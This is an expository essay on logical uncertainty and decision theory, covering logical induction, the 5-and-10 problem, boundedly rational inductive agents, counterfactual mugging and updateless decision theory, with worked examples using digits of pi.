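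*Logical Induction* also proves a version for cases in which the overall fraction of true sentences never converges. Suppose the parity of one distant digit decides a single sentence, the next digit decides ten sentences, the next a hundred, and so on. One digit can then make almost all the sentences so far true, and the next can make almost all of them false. The price of sentence n on day n still approaches 50 cents, provided that half the sentences are true in every selection that can be computed efficiently and is spread out enough for each answer to arrive before the next choice.

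Under the same assumption, the price of a $10 ticket on "even" approaches $5 for these distant digits. This gives a reason to prefer $5 to $9.90, which Hacking's rule did not. But the reason applies to a long series of tickets, and the woman has been offered only one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, the market would still satisfy the criterion if every price on day 23 were set to zero. So an agent that pays $9.90 for the ticket today does not violate the criterion, as long as such mistakes eventually stop.

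### What else the criterion guarantees

Many other properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs usually describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. For example, a distant digit must be exactly one of 0 to 9. If the ten shares cost 15 cents each, a trader could sell one of each for $1.50 and owe exactly $1. The ten prices for the digit in position Ack(n, n) must therefore add up to nearly $1 by day n, and this requires no assumption about how the digits behave.

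Logical inductors also learn general patterns before they have proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. Running the program on any one input proves the claim for that input, but this may take longer and longer as the inputs grow. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows, possibly long before the program finishes running on that input. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying these shares below $1 and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

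The price of any single sentence settles over time, because a trader could buy low and sell high forever if it kept swinging. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If arithmetic can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. The price cannot sink to zero because a trader could then buy one share when it falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. That trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but its shares would pay out an unlimited amount in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true.

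The agent's current prices also match the prices it expects to assign later. If it could predict that a class of sentences would be worth more next month, a trader could profit by buying them now.

### Putting a value on an unfinished computation

A ticket on a digit pays all or nothing, but a payoff can also be any number that a long computation produces. Garrabrant and colleagues represent such a number with what they call a logically uncertain variable, a formula that the background theory proves to hold of exactly one number. An example is "the output of program f on input 7", where f always finishes. The output is already fixed, but an agent that has not run the program can treat it much as a statistician treats a random quantity.

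For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value at precision k is

E(X) = (1/k) × [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k−1)/k")],

where P is the price of a sentence. On day n they set k equal to n, so the estimate becomes finer as time passes. Suppose a contract pays $10 times X, and on day 4 the relevant prices are as follows.

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| X > 0 | $0.96 |
| X > ¼ | $0.80 |
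| X > ½ | $0.50 |
| X > ¾ | $0.14 |

The prices add up to $2.40. A quarter of that is 0.60, so the contract is worth about $6. This estimate is rough because it uses only four steps, and 0.60 may be too high by as much as 0.25 even if the prices are coherent.

The textbook method instead divides the range into intervals, multiplies each interval's value by its probability, and adds the results. This can fail if the agent has not yet worked out that X has only one value. The agent might price both "X is between ½ and ¾" and "X is between ¾ and 1" at 90 cents. Even if each interval is valued at its lower end, these two contribute 0.9 × ½ + 0.9 × ¾, or about 1.13, which is more than X's maximum of 1. The formula above always gives an answer from 0 to 1.

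An agent that maximizes expected utility needs this sort of number. If each act's utility is a logically uncertain variable with known bounds, the agent can rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and estimate it without finishing the computation. In the long run, the expected value of a yes-or-no variable approaches the price of the corresponding sentence, and the expected value of a weighted sum approaches the weighted sum of the expected values. But the definition of a logically uncertain variable excludes a program that might run forever, unless the background theory can prove that the formula defining the variable picks out exactly one number.

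### Other ways to assign probabilities to sentences

In 1964 Haim Gaifman worked out how the laws of probability apply to all the sentences of a formal language. Probabilities that are coherent in his sense describe an agent that has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs.

An agent that is still thinking could give every sentence a probability of 0 and raise it to 1 if a proof turns up. It would end up certain of every theorem, but until it proved the value of a distant digit, it would give each of the ten possible values a probability of 0. In 2012, Abram Demski proposed a much better method, a computable procedure whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. But coherence in the limit allows an agent to believe almost anything along the way. The agent could be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and correct itself only when the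 program finishes. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the main advantage of logical induction is that it guarantees credences become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

Under a prior that Marcus Hutter and three co-authors proposed in 2013, an agent's credence in a general law approaches 1 as it sees more and more instances and no exceptions. Gaifman had also suggested this requirement. Sawin and Demski soon proved that no computable procedure can approximate that prior. No method can be computable, coherent in the limit and also meet Gaifman's requirement. Logical induction gives up Gaifman's requirement. For the slow program above, the price of each instance approaches $1, but the price of "every output is 0, 1 or 2" stays below $1 forever if arithmetic cannot prove it. This requirement seems the right one to give up, since a payoff usually depends on particular computations.

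Recent work gives more reason to think that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and leaves only empirical claims uncertain. They show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, and so no program can compute them. Such a formula would also define the set of true arithmetical sentences, since those are the ones with probability 1, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define that set. Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed to count a prior as definable if a formula defines it for simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the mathematics, which was the reason for using such a rich language.

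They then try a weaker framework, based on what arithmetic can prove instead of what is true. Its probabilities are definable but still not computable. Logical induction is consistent with this result because its prices are computable on each day but become fully coherent only in the limit, where they are no longer computable.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures the incoherence of language models by the profit a trader could guarantee with bets of at most $1 in total, much as Seidenfeld and colleagues do for people. Credences of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation score 0.1, because a trader can sell half a share of each for 60 cents in total and owe exactly 50 cents. The model should also give the same credence however someone words the question. This measure applies to a finite set of claims at a single moment, so it is much easier to use than the logical induction criterion.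 But it would not detect a bad price for a digit of pi, because credences of 0.99 in "even" and 0.01 in "odd" offer no guaranteed profit to a trader that cannot derive the digit.

The 2016 theory is still a standard reference. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

### Limits of the method

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and there is no useful limit on how long that may be. They prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of $1. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is a theorem. We could search for a proof while checking whether the price was still too low after the calculated day.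 One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that is not a theorem ends up strictly below $1. But a classic result shows that no program can decide this for arithmetic.

The algorithm is also very slow, because each day it has to simulate more traders and search blindly for a suitable list of prices. Restricting the traders to simpler programs would make it faster, but the prices would then reflect fewer patterns. Experiments, they say, would have to show whether a practical version could work in some narrow field. It is also hard to see why a particular price moves. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent".

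A logical inductor does not select which questions to spend computation on, and there is no obvious way to steer it towards a chosen one. An agent that has bet on one digit of pi should spend its time on that digit or on related facts. A logical inductor might supply the credences needed to calculate Halpern and Pass's value of a computation, but it would not end the regress of deciding how much to compute.

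Logical induction is also weak on questions about what would follow if a known mathematical fact were false. In 1993, before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could say something sensible about what its failure would imply. A logical inductor can estimate the probability of A given B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. This may well give a sensible answer while B is unsettled. Once the deductive process has refuted B, both prices go to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee that the ratio means anything. An agent that has learned that a digit is odd therefore cannot rely on these prices to work out what would have happened if the digit had been even.

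A logical inductor only sets prices. An agent that uses those prices as credences to choose actions also needs a decision rule, which the theory does not include. Making that agent updateless is a further problem.

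## Repeated choices whose payoffs are too hard to compute

Suppose an agent that already has a logical inductor's prices must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It keeps the bill it takes and cares only about money. An obvious rule is to take the bill with the higher estimated payoff, but an agent following this rule can take the $5 forever. If it mistakenly expects to get nothing from taking the $10, it takes the $5, gets $5 as expected, and sees nothing that would correct its mistake.

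Decision theorists call this the 5 and 10 problem. *5-and-10*, a short wiki article, gives an informal version in which an agent supposes that it takes the $5, remembers that it always takes the larger sum, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10. An agent that knows its own habits can therefore struggle to reason about acting differently. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, estimating the result of taking the $10 requires dividing zero by zero. A logical inductor has the same problem with a refuted sentence.

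### How the mistake survives

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that a proof can even lead an agent to make this mistake. Their agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

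1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, axioms that prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" also prove P itself.

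P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

A logical inductor can make the same mistake without a proof. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. Every day this trader buys contracts that push the expected payoff from taking the $10 down to $0. The agent therefore takes the $5. The contracts are conditional on taking the $10, so the market cancels them and the trader has its money back for the next day. Better-informed traders cannot profit by betting the other way, because the market cancels their bets too. The logical induction criterion forbids only prices that a trader could exploit, so it allows this one.

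The difficulty is that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. A reply to Garrabrant's essay points out that an inductor whose beliefs were consistent with everything already proved would get this case right, since it is easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. The difficulty remains when the payoffs are too hard to prove anything about. Garrabrant's other obstacle is that nobody knows how to make a logical inductor updateless about computations.

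One remedy is for the agent to take each action at random with some small probability, so that it collects evidence about all of them. Garrabrant finds that such an agent does learn to take the $10 almost every time. But a random action could be disastrous, and its results can also mislead. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer would not hire her if she were the sort of person who steals, but may not foresee a theft if she steals only at random, and she may profit well from it. The results of random thefts therefore don't show her whether stealing is a good policy.

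### Hypotheses, promises and tests

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) develop a theory that never refers to the reward an untaken option would have given. Their agent faces an endless series of rounds. In each round it sees a finite list of options, picks one and states an estimate of its reward, then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. It tries to do well only in the current round.

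A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld compares hypotheses to people advising a chess player, one of whom might recommend a knight move and promise 0.6 points. The theory is relative to a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit, and it places two requirements on the agent.

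It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. Let eₜ be its estimate in round t and rₜ its reward. Then for every ε > 0, however small, there must be a round after which

[(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T ≤ ε for every later round T.

The agent must also cover every hypothesis in the set. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens in only finitely many rounds, the agent need not do anything. If it happens in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. The record of a hypothesis is the sum of (reward − promise) over its tests so far. The values of this record in the rounds where the hypothesis outpromises the agent must fall without limit. An agent can therefore keep rejecting high promises only if tests keep showing that they are too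 high.

Either requirement alone would be easy to meet. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can outpromise an agent that always estimates 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use the term "boundedly rational inductive agent" for an agent that meets both requirements.

Such an agent cannot keep taking the $5. If $10 counts as a reward of 1 and $5 as a reward of 0.5, one hypothesis is "take the $10, for a reward of 1". An agent that always took the $5 could not keep its estimate near 1 without overestimating, so this hypothesis would promise more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent would then have to test the hypothesis, and every test would yield exactly the promised reward. The hypothesis's record would stay at 0, so the agent could reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must estimate 1, and to avoid overestimating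 it must take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why the agent cannot simply drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward. Suppose the options are numbers, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above one half, if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first hypothesis when the best option is 0.3 and the second when the options are 0.6 and 0.9, the second looks twice as good. Promises remove this bias because the agent compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that round.

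### A sure 0.4 against a digit of pi

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both requirements by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some play money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if a new, very distant digit of pi is even and 0 if it is odd. Let there be three hypotheses, each with 1 unit of money:

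- Safe recommends the sure amount and promises 0.4.
- Bet recommends the bet and promises 0.45.
- Boast recommends the sure amount and promises 0.8.

If the first four digits that the agent bets on are odd, even, even and odd, the auction runs as follows.

| Round | Winner and bid | Option taken | Reward | Winner's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boast, 0.80 | Sure amount | 0.4 | 0.60 |
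| 2 | Boast, 0.60 | Sure amount | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Bet, 0.45 | Bet (odd) | 0 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Bet, 0.45 | Bet (even) | 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | Bet, 0.45 | Bet (even) | 1 | 1.65 |
| 6 | Bet, 0.45 | Bet (odd) | 0 | 1.20 |

Boast loses its influence after two rounds because its savings can no longer cover its promises. Bet gains 0.05 a round on average, and its savings will cover its losses in most unlucky runs. The agent earns 2.8 in six rounds, compared with 2.4 from always taking the sure amount.

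If the digit in round 4 had also been odd, Bet would have had only 0.10 left. Safe would have outbid it in every later round, and the agent would have taken the sure 0.4 forever. Two unlucky digits would have caused the 5 and 10 problem again. To prevent this, the real auction also gives every hypothesis an allowance. If the allowance in round n is 1/n, the total grows without limit, so Bet will eventually be able to bid 0.45 again, but the average allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

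The allowance also leads to useless tests. Suppose that by round 1,000 Bet is rich and bids 0.45 every time. Boast must bid slightly more than 0.45 to win and gets back only 0.40, so each win uses up about 0.05 of its allowance. Between rounds 1,000 and 2,000 it receives about 0.69, enough for about 13 wins. The agent loses about 0.1 each time Boast wins, because it takes the sure 0.4 instead of a bet worth 0.5, so it loses about 1.3 in total. The same figures hold between rounds 1,000,000 and 2,000,000. The total loss from testing therefore grows without limit, but the average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

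The auction meets both requirements because of the allowance. No bidder's money can fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance, which becomes negligible when averaged over the rounds. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent infinitely often, it must have too little money to bid its full promise in those rounds. Since its total allowance grows without limit, its losses in tests must also grow without limit.

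### What the agent earns

Bet earns more than it promises, so hypotheses that promise 0.49 or 0.499 for the same bet can outbid it and still profit. They push the agent's estimate up towards 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general result for pseudorandom payoffs. Suppose an option has a known mean payoff in each round, and no rule the agent has time to compute can predict its payoffs better than the mean does. Then in the long run the agent earns at least the mean on average. In their example, the sure amount changes from round to round. The agent learns to bet when the sure amount is below one half and to take the sure amount when it is above, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

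As with logical induction, this relies on the unproved assumption that the nth digit of pi is hard to guess in fewer than about n steps.

They also prove that if some option always pays at least a certain amount, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the amount, the agent earns at least that much on average. This holds even when one option pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to pick and would then prefer the other, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns that the second option pays nothing whenever the agent picks it, and settles on the first.

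The auction is also fast. If every hypothesis runs within some time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time, because it only has to find the highest bid and doesn't have to search for prices as a logical inductor does. But the agent must be slower than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a payoff of 1, and the agent would never test it.

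This speed comes with a weaker form of learning. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld notes that if the options were different prices for a ticket on a digit, the agent would pick every price infinitely often, including absurd ones. It would pick absurd prices less and less often but never settle completely, whereas a logical inductor's prices for such tickets do settle.

Computer scientists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by following the best strategy in some set. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, this standard favours the wrong choice. Somebody calculates how likely the agent is to take the left of two boxes, then puts $1 million in each box for every percentage point of that probability and an extra dollar in the right box. An agent that always takes the left box gets $100 million each time, and one that always takes the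 right box gets $1. But with the contents held fixed, the right box always holds a dollar more, so an agent that minimises regret learns to take it. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the left box, because the hypothesis that predicts $100 million for doing so proves accurate. For this to work, whoever fills the boxes must also foresee the agent's tests. Otherwise, taking the right box would pay an extra dollar in every test, and the agent could learn the wrong lesson, as the security guard does.

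### Two such agents playing each other

Suppose two of these agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 0.7 each, and if both defect, they get 0.3 each. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and it guarantees at least 0.3.

In game theory, a "folk theorem" is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible in a game. Oesterheld and colleagues prove one for their agents. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action (0.3 here), some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will settle into a pattern as close to it as we like. Conversely, each agent earns at least its guaranteed amount on average, provided that its hypotheses include the simplest ones.

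The proof shows how cooperation can last. Suppose both agents estimate 0.6 in every round and cooperate in 90% of rounds. In the other rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.6 while the other agent defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns only 0.3 in each test, so its record falls without limit and the agent may keep rejecting it. Both agents earn at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on average, so they don't overestimate. In the usual folk theorems, players cooperate because they fear later punishment, but these agents don't care about future rounds.

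But someone has to design the two agents together so that one defects exactly when the other is testing. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it also allows a pair that earns barely more than 0.3 each. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent playing an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, because the two always act alike. Cooperation can break down if hypotheses in one agent can act differently from their counterparts in the other. In his experiments, which used simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He was unsure whether cooperation could arise without careful tuning.

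### One-off choices and fatal tests

Like those of logical induction, these guarantees all concern the long run, so they don't help the woman with a single ticket. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could in practice give us the odds at which to bet on an open conjecture. The rounds can differ, since a hypothesis can specialise in one rare sort of choice and promise 0 the rest of the time, but there must be enough choices of that sort to learn from. How long the learning takes depends on how soon the auction funds a good hypothesis and how much it spends on bad ones.

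The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. Oesterheld notes that we can ignore someone's predictions and still check later whether they came true, but if we ignore advice to exercise more, we never find out whether it was good. A logical inductor can give an untested trader a tiny stake that hardly moves the prices. The agent can't divide up a decision like this, so he says that if it has a disastrous hypothesis, it will make a "disastrous decision every once in a while".

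In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) examines whether an observer can judge advice that nobody follows. A government makes decisions, an opposition recommends alternatives, and the public sees only the results of the government's decisions. Each side cares only about convincing the public that it is better informed. If both choose at the same time, some scoring rule will identify the better-informed side in the long run. But when there are only two options, any such rule can lead the government to choose so badly that the public gets no more than half the best achievable welfare, which is no better than picking at random. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues avoids this conflict because its hypotheses are fixed programs that don't adapt their advice to win, and because the agent can follow a recommendation and observe the resulting payoff. However, because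 the agent has to follow recommendations to test them, it cannot avoid dangerous tests.

The most serious problem is that the long-run guarantees give no protection against a single irreversible mistake. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.5 in every round or press a button that reduces all its rewards to zero forever. Some hypothesis recommends pressing the button and promises 0.6. If the agent never pressed it, it would earn 0.5 a round, so its estimate would be below 0.6 infinitely often. It would then have to test the hypothesis, which it can only do by pressing the button. So every agent that meets the two requirements for this hypothesis must eventually press it. Afterwards, the agent can still meet both requirements perfectly by estimating a reward of zero and getting it.

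### Extending the auction to plans

The agent cares only about the current round, so it also ignores damage it could easily foresee. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could instead promise the total of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less, and that the auction could pay the winner gradually as the rewards arrive. He had not worked out the details. One complication is that a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan must expect the agent to interrupt it to test something foolish.

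*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, an essay based on joint thinking with Sam Eisenstat, considers letting bidders buy a whole sequence of actions at once. If owners never have to sell, a bidder that starts rich can hold on to long plans cheaply and use the income to keep better bidders out. If owners must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, there is a different problem. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss that pays 15 for heads and 5 for tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for it. But another bidder, the "hyena", can wait for the toss and buy the plan for 11 only if the coin lands heads. The sensible bidder now gets 11 or 5, an average of 8, so it will bid no more than 8. The agent may then choose another action worth 9 instead.

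Competition between hyenas might solve this by raising the price after heads towards 15. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose such a market as a direction for research. It builds on machine-learning systems older than the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues. At each step, the highest bidder buys the right to act from the previous owner, collects the reward from its own action, and then sells the right to the next bidder. If the market reaches equilibrium, each bid equals the value of everything that can still be earned from that point. A bidder whose action helps to earn a later reward therefore receives its share when it sells.

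## An offer that depends on what you would have done had a digit been different

Omega's offer about a digit of pi began as a puzzle about a coin. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Omega explains these rules and makes its request after the coin has landed tails.

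Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, so the agent can't gain from a reputation as a payer. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract binding it to pay, and its only choice now is whether to keep $100 or lose it.

### Judging the policy instead of the act

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each thing it might observe. Here there are two to compare.

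| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateful agent revises its credences and then picks the best act. Once it has seen tails, its credence in heads is zero, so the $10,000 adds nothing to the expected value of paying. Paying is worth −$100, so the agent refuses. The two leading decision theories in philosophy also recommend refusing. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory rates it by what it gives the agent reason to expect. After tails, paying only loses $100 by either measure.

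Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which puts the reader in the position of a program. The program knows its own source code, receives an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of the later version of the theory. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the program computes

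EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E runs over the ways things could turn out, M(f, E) is the prior credence that E happens if the program implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. None of this depends on the input. The program finds the mapping with the highest total, reads its input, and returns whatever that mapping prescribes. "The coin landed tails" therefore only tells the program which line of the policy to carry out. The best policy contains the line "pay if asked", so the program pays.

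Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who heard of the game before the toss should commit to paying if it could. They disagree about an agent who had no such chance. A reader of Nesov's essay tried to make paying feel natural by imagining a lottery with two tickets left, each costing $100 and one worth $10,000. You are away, so a neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would repay him. But as another reader answered, repaying a neighbour keeps a friend and encourages future favours, and Nesov has excluded such benefits.

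Philosophers who reject UDT can accept every number in the table. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one central case, an agent sees two boxes and may take one or both. A predictor has put $1,000 in the first, and $1 million in the second if it foresaw that the agent would take only the second. Schwarz holds that taking both is rational because it always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and that most who take both leave with $1,000, but he thinks this shows only that the predictor rewards irrational people. Someone could likewise refuse Omega and agree that payers do better on average.

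The $4,950 also depends on which predictors the agent thought it might meet. Suppose a rival of Omega's gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the agent's prior credence that it will meet the rival and not Omega, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't ignore the rival just because it met Omega. This is less damaging than it looks, since nobody has a reason to think such rivals are common, but it means that UDT yields no recommendation without a prior.

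### How Omega could find out

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), a digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the agent initially assigned "even" a probability of one half, the table is the same as before, with "odd" replacing heads and "even" replacing tails.

Replacing the coin with a digit creates a new difficulty for Omega. With the coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails" and see what it does. If the game instead concerns the 10,001st digit, which is 5, Omega has to find out what the agent would do if that digit were even. Theorists call claims of this kind logical counterfactuals. *How Counterfactual Are Logical Counterfactuals?* explains them with the example "Suppose π=3, what would that imply?"

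Simply predicting the agent's behaviour gives the wrong result. Nesov imagines a program that gives up $100 if the digit is odd and otherwise does nothing. The program pays when run on the 10,001st digit, which is odd, but it would never pay if the digit were even, the only case in which Omega asks for the money.

Nesov's solution is to edit the program, which contains a subroutine that calculates the digit and a test of whether the result is odd. Omega replaces that test with the answer "false" and runs the edited program, which doesn't pay, so Omega keeps its $10,000. The edit introduces no contradiction because it produces a different but valid program, just as replacing "heads" with "tails" in the agent's memory would.

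This works only if Omega can find the right part to edit. A reader asked Nesov what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal would put a 3 in front of the 8 and get 38. A computer that multiplies in binary may never work out 3 × 3 as a separate step, so there would be nothing to change. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", meaning that the supposition makes sense only once we have located the fact in a particular system. He also admitted that the relevant subroutine might be buried in obscure code. He proposed that the meaning of the question determines what to edit, but this doesn't give Omega a procedure for finding it.

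Omega could instead run the unedited program and give it the statement "the digit is even" as input. A program's response to an input is well defined, so this removes the obscurity. It also changes the question from what the agent would do if the digit were even to what it would do if told that the digit is even. An agent that can calculate the digit may notice that the statement is false.

The discussion of Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) produced another method. In logic a false premise implies everything, so "the digit is even" implies both that the agent pays and that it refuses. But the two proofs can differ greatly in length. The first may only require following the agent's program to its instruction to pay, while the second requires calculating 10,001 digits of pi, finding that the last is odd, and deriving from the contradiction that the agent refuses.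 Slepnev suggested that Omega should accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof.

These methods can disagree about the same agent. Consider three agents that have heard Omega say the digit is even:

- Trusting pays without checking.
- Matching calculates the digit and pays if Omega is right.
- Contrary calculates the digit and pays only if Omega is wrong.

Suppose the digit is in fact odd, and there is a short proof that the agents' subroutine calculates pi correctly. Omega then reaches the following verdicts on whether each agent would have paid.

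| Agent | Omega edits the subroutine | Omega feeds in a false statement | Omega compares proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Matching | Pays | Refuses | Pays |
| Contrary | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

If Omega edits the subroutine, Matching calculates an even digit, sees that it agrees with Omega, and pays. Comparing proofs also leads Matching to pay, because the quick argument is "the digit is even, the subroutine is correct, so the two agree". A false statement doesn't change the calculation, so Matching catches the error and refuses.

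We can't say whether the agent should pay until we specify Omega's method, because the method changes what each policy is worth before anyone knows the digit. If Omega feeds in false statements, Contrary collects $10,000 if the digit is odd and keeps its $100 if it is even, so its policy is worth $5,000. Trusting is worth $4,950. Matching is worth −$50, because it pays when the digit is even and gets nothing when it is odd. If Omega edits the subroutine instead, Matching is worth $4,950 and Contrary is worth $0.

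### The argument from writing a successor

The best argument for paying doesn't require the agent to imagine that pi is different. Slepnev adapted the argument from Wei Dai's problem about two agents bargaining over a digit.

1. An AI must write a program, P, which will later receive Omega's offer. The AI can't calculate the digit, but P will have as much computing power as it needs. Whatever P wins or loses goes to the AI.
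2. For this purpose, writing P comes down to a single choice, namely whether P pays if asked.
3. If P is a payer, the AI gains $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If P is a refuser, nothing changes hands. Choosing a payer is therefore the same as accepting a bet on the digit.
4. The AI's credence in each answer is one half, so the bet is worth $4,950 and the AI should accept it.
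5. P must then pay even after it has proved that the digit is even, and even if the proof is as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4 is to us.

An AI that accepts bets on digits of pi will therefore write a successor that pays. If the same AI would refuse to pay in P's position, its successor would act differently from it, and it would rewrite itself to match if it could. Theorists call such an agent reflectively inconsistent. Slepnev concluded that consistency seems to require a fixed "logical prior", a set of credences about mathematics that the agent keeps using for such choices whatever it later proves. He found this startling and asked whether it could be avoided.

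I see no gap in steps 1, 4 and 5, but step 3 works only if Omega reads P's choice correctly. If Omega feeds in false statements, the AI can do better than a payer by writing Contrary, and the choice isn't a single yes or no. The argument is sound for an Omega that edits subroutines or compares proofs.

Some readers wondered why the AI wouldn't have P calculate the digit and do whatever pays best. For an ordinary bet, it should. If P would win $10,000 if the digit is odd and lose $100 if it is even, accepting blindly is worth $4,950 on average, while calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd is worth $5,000. But with Omega's offer, a P that calculates and then refuses in the even case forfeits the $10,000 in the odd case. Under a good decision theory, P should therefore use the calculation for the ordinary bet and disregard it for Omega's offer.

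Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt, made largely with Paul Christiano, to design an agent that does both. They first tried to build a prior over mathematical theories by adding axioms one at a time and rejecting any that led to a contradiction by a short proof. This process could get stuck because sometimes both a statement and its negation led quickly to contradictions. They then tried scoring each theory by how many consistency tests it passed, but this made arithmetic "counterfactually imply" both its own consistency and its own inconsistency.

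The version that worked uses random proofs. The agent gives weight to several theories, such as ordinary arithmetic plus either "the billionth digit of pi is even" or "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these two theories is inconsistent, but the agent's makers don't know which. To evaluate a program B, the agent considers valid proofs drawn at random from the theories, with a probability that depends on their length. Among proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, its utility is u", it uses the share for each value of u as the probability of that value. Because the agent chooses a program rather than an act, it can choose "calculate the digit, then decide" for the ordinary bet and "pay" for Omega's offer.

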